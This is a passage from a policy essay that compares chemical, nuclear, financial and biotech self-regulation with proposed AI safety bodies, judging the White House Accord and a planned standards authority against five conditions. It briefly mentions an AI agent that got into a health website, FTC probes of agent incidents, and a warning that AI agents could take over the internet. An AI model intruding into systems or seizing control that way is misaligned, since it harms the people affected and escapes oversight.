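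The Chemical Manufacturers Association created the Responsible Care code in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. It covered more than 100 management practices, from preventing pollution to preparing for emergencies. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and the code did not require outside checks. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had not expelled any by the time King and Lenox published their study in 2000.

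#### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox compared members with non-members using federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants. The plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The records ran from 1987 to 1996, covering years before and after the code began.

The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated each plant's expected emissions from its number of employees, separately for each branch of the industry and each year. A plant's score was the standardised difference between its actual and expected emissions.

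Dirtier companies were more likely to be members. Members improved their scores 0.045 points a year more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes, but statistically significant. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, they could not distinguish the effect of membership from zero, but that comparison relied on only the few companies that joined or left during the period.

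After 1989, the yearly rate at which non-members reduced their total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by about two. The whole industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members were getting cleaner too, but the code doesn't seem to have been the reason.

The study is much stronger evidence that Responsible Care failed to help than that it did harm. The study's main models explained less than 7% of the variation in improvement. Members may have reported their emissions more fully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. Responsible Care may also have helped indirectly, by drawing public attention to companies that had not joined.

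King and Lenox think that some companies joined for protection from public pressure and then made less effort. They add that a trade association can defend its members' reputation by changing what people think of the industry, even if the companies' practices stay the same. AI companies face the same temptation because their customers and neighbours can't easily see how safe a model is.

The chemical association later tightened its programme. By 2002 it had introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that said his research with Lenox had directly helped improve the association's programme.

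### Brokers and biologists

FINRA, the brokers' regulator that the AI companies have taken as their model, can fine or expel its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Public governors outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports continuing worry that the public governors develop conflicts of interest over time.

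FINRA shows that an industry-funded body can bind a whole industry if the law makes membership compulsory. How much safer it makes investors is harder to measure, because compulsory membership leaves no similar group of non-member brokers for comparison. A public majority on the board may not be essential, since all 14 of INPO's directors in 2007 came from the utilities it inspected.

In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California set shared standards for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that an experiment might create a new infectious disease. Stix and Maas report that the scientists' openness has been credited with informing the public and policymakers. The following year, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines for the laboratories it funded, so a scientist who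 ignored them could lose a grant.

Nobody's funding depended on following the Asilomar AI principles of 2017. The biologists also agreed before their technology became a large industry, so few of them had investors or products to protect.

### Five conditions

These cases suggest five conditions for a durable set of common rules, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

1. One member's accident hurts the rest. This is a good explanation of why companies form a safety body, but a poor one of whether it works. Chemical companies shared a bad reputation, and their code still didn't make members improve faster.
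2. Every company that could cause the accident belongs. The evidence for this is weak. INPO and FINRA both have full membership, but adding more companies to Responsible Care would probably have achieved little, because its existing members did no better than outsiders.
3. Someone other than the company inspects it. The evidence is moderate. INPO inspected plants while Responsible Care relied on self-assessment, and King says that more successful programmes often use third parties. INPO's inspectors come from the same industry, so an inspector need not be a stranger to it, at least when a missed fault would hurt the inspector's employer too.
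4. Breaking the rules is expensive. The evidence is again moderate, and the comparison is revealing because neither INPO nor the chemical association had expelled anyone. A utility outside INPO would struggle to insure its reactors, whereas a chemical company could carry on without its trade association.
5. A government stands behind the body. The NRC, the SEC and a federal research funder did so in three of the four cases. The evidence is moderate, but it is hard to separate this condition from the fourth, because the government often supplies the penalty. When a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore oil drilling in 2010, its co-chairman wanted it in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

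Four cases can't show which of the five conditions matters most. Only the chemical study had a comparison group, and the nuclear and chemical industries differed in other ways. King and Lenox note that government regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities, so a utility that spent more on safety faced less risk of losing business to rivals.

### The Accord and the standards authority

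An accident at one AI company can already have some consequences for the others. Australia's planned law would cover every frontier developer, although the agent that got into the health website was OpenAI's. The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over a series of incidents involving agents, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. But an AI company can also gain customers when a rival has an accident, so its interests are more mixed than a nuclear utility's.

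The White House Accord and the planned standards authority do worse on the other conditions:

| | White House Accord | Planned standards authority |
|---|---|---|
| Full membership | Six American companies | Three founders; wider membership undecided |
| Independent inspection | Each company hires its own auditor | Would support outside testers; may test models itself |
| Costly penalties | None | None announced |
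| Government backstop | The president's support, but no legal force | None planned at launch |

The current Accord resembles early Responsible Care more than INPO. Its outside auditor is a real improvement, but each company still writes its own standards. AI Central, a newsletter critical of the large companies, points out that the Accord, at 308 words, uses "should" throughout and that the signatories already had such controls. The newsletter also objects to a line saying the measures "may make sense to codify", which it sees as a way for the companies to write their own law. That objection may be right, but codifying the measures is also the most direct way to add the penalties the Accord lacks.

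The standards authority could become more like INPO if it tested models itself, but its membership is a more immediate problem. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) relays a report that Meta and many open-weight developers are not expected to be evaluated in the first round, though they could be later if their models became capable enough. According to the same account, an earlier plan for a public-private regulator stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang publicly opposed new regulation. Their opposition therefore helped deprive the authority of government backing, and Meta may also remain outside it.

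The founders may not be able to impose the penalties themselves because, as King and Lenox note, antitrust law often limits how far members of a trade association can punish one another. Congress could solve this by making membership compulsory, as it is for brokers. If Congress doesn't act, insurers or large customers could provide the penalty needed in the two-company game by refusing to deal with a developer that failed its inspection.

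Funding is another weakness. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes letting AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but funding the writing of standards only from neutral sources. This seems sensible because testing needs the companies' money and computers, while writing a standard is comparatively cheap.

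### Where the comparison breaks down

There are fewer frontier AI companies than the 27 members INPO had in 2007. Small groups usually cooperate more easily, partly because one member may value the common good enough to contribute more than its share. But in a group this small, a single refusal leaves a large gap. INPO could still have improved most American reactors after losing one of its 27 utilities, whereas a dangerous AI model could spread everywhere if Meta stays out of the standards authority and publishes its weights.

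AI also changes faster than reactors do. INPO developed its methods around large conventional plants and is having trouble with new designs. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors was in INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to another of the nine said it was too early to commit, because INPO's model might need adapting to small reactors. An AI standards body would face that problem with almost every new generation of models.

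The hazard from AI is also harder to measure. Nuclear engineers can count emergency shutdowns and radiation doses, but there is no settled science for assessing frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations paper. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law required plants to report their emissions, and they warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. An AI standards body could fail for years without anyone being able to prove it. Compulsory incident reports would provide some of the evidence needed, which is another reason to start with them.

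An enemy might learn how to build a weapon from a test of a frontier model, but rarely could from a nuclear inspector's report. The Council on Foreign Relations paper predicts that a body with early access to every company's models would become a major target for spies. The body would therefore have to keep more secrets than INPO does, and outsiders would find it harder to judge its work.

INPO also had time to establish itself. Some members challenged it during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority, according to slides published by the think tank CSIS. If Amodei is even roughly right about how soon a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, an AI standards body would need strong powers from the start.
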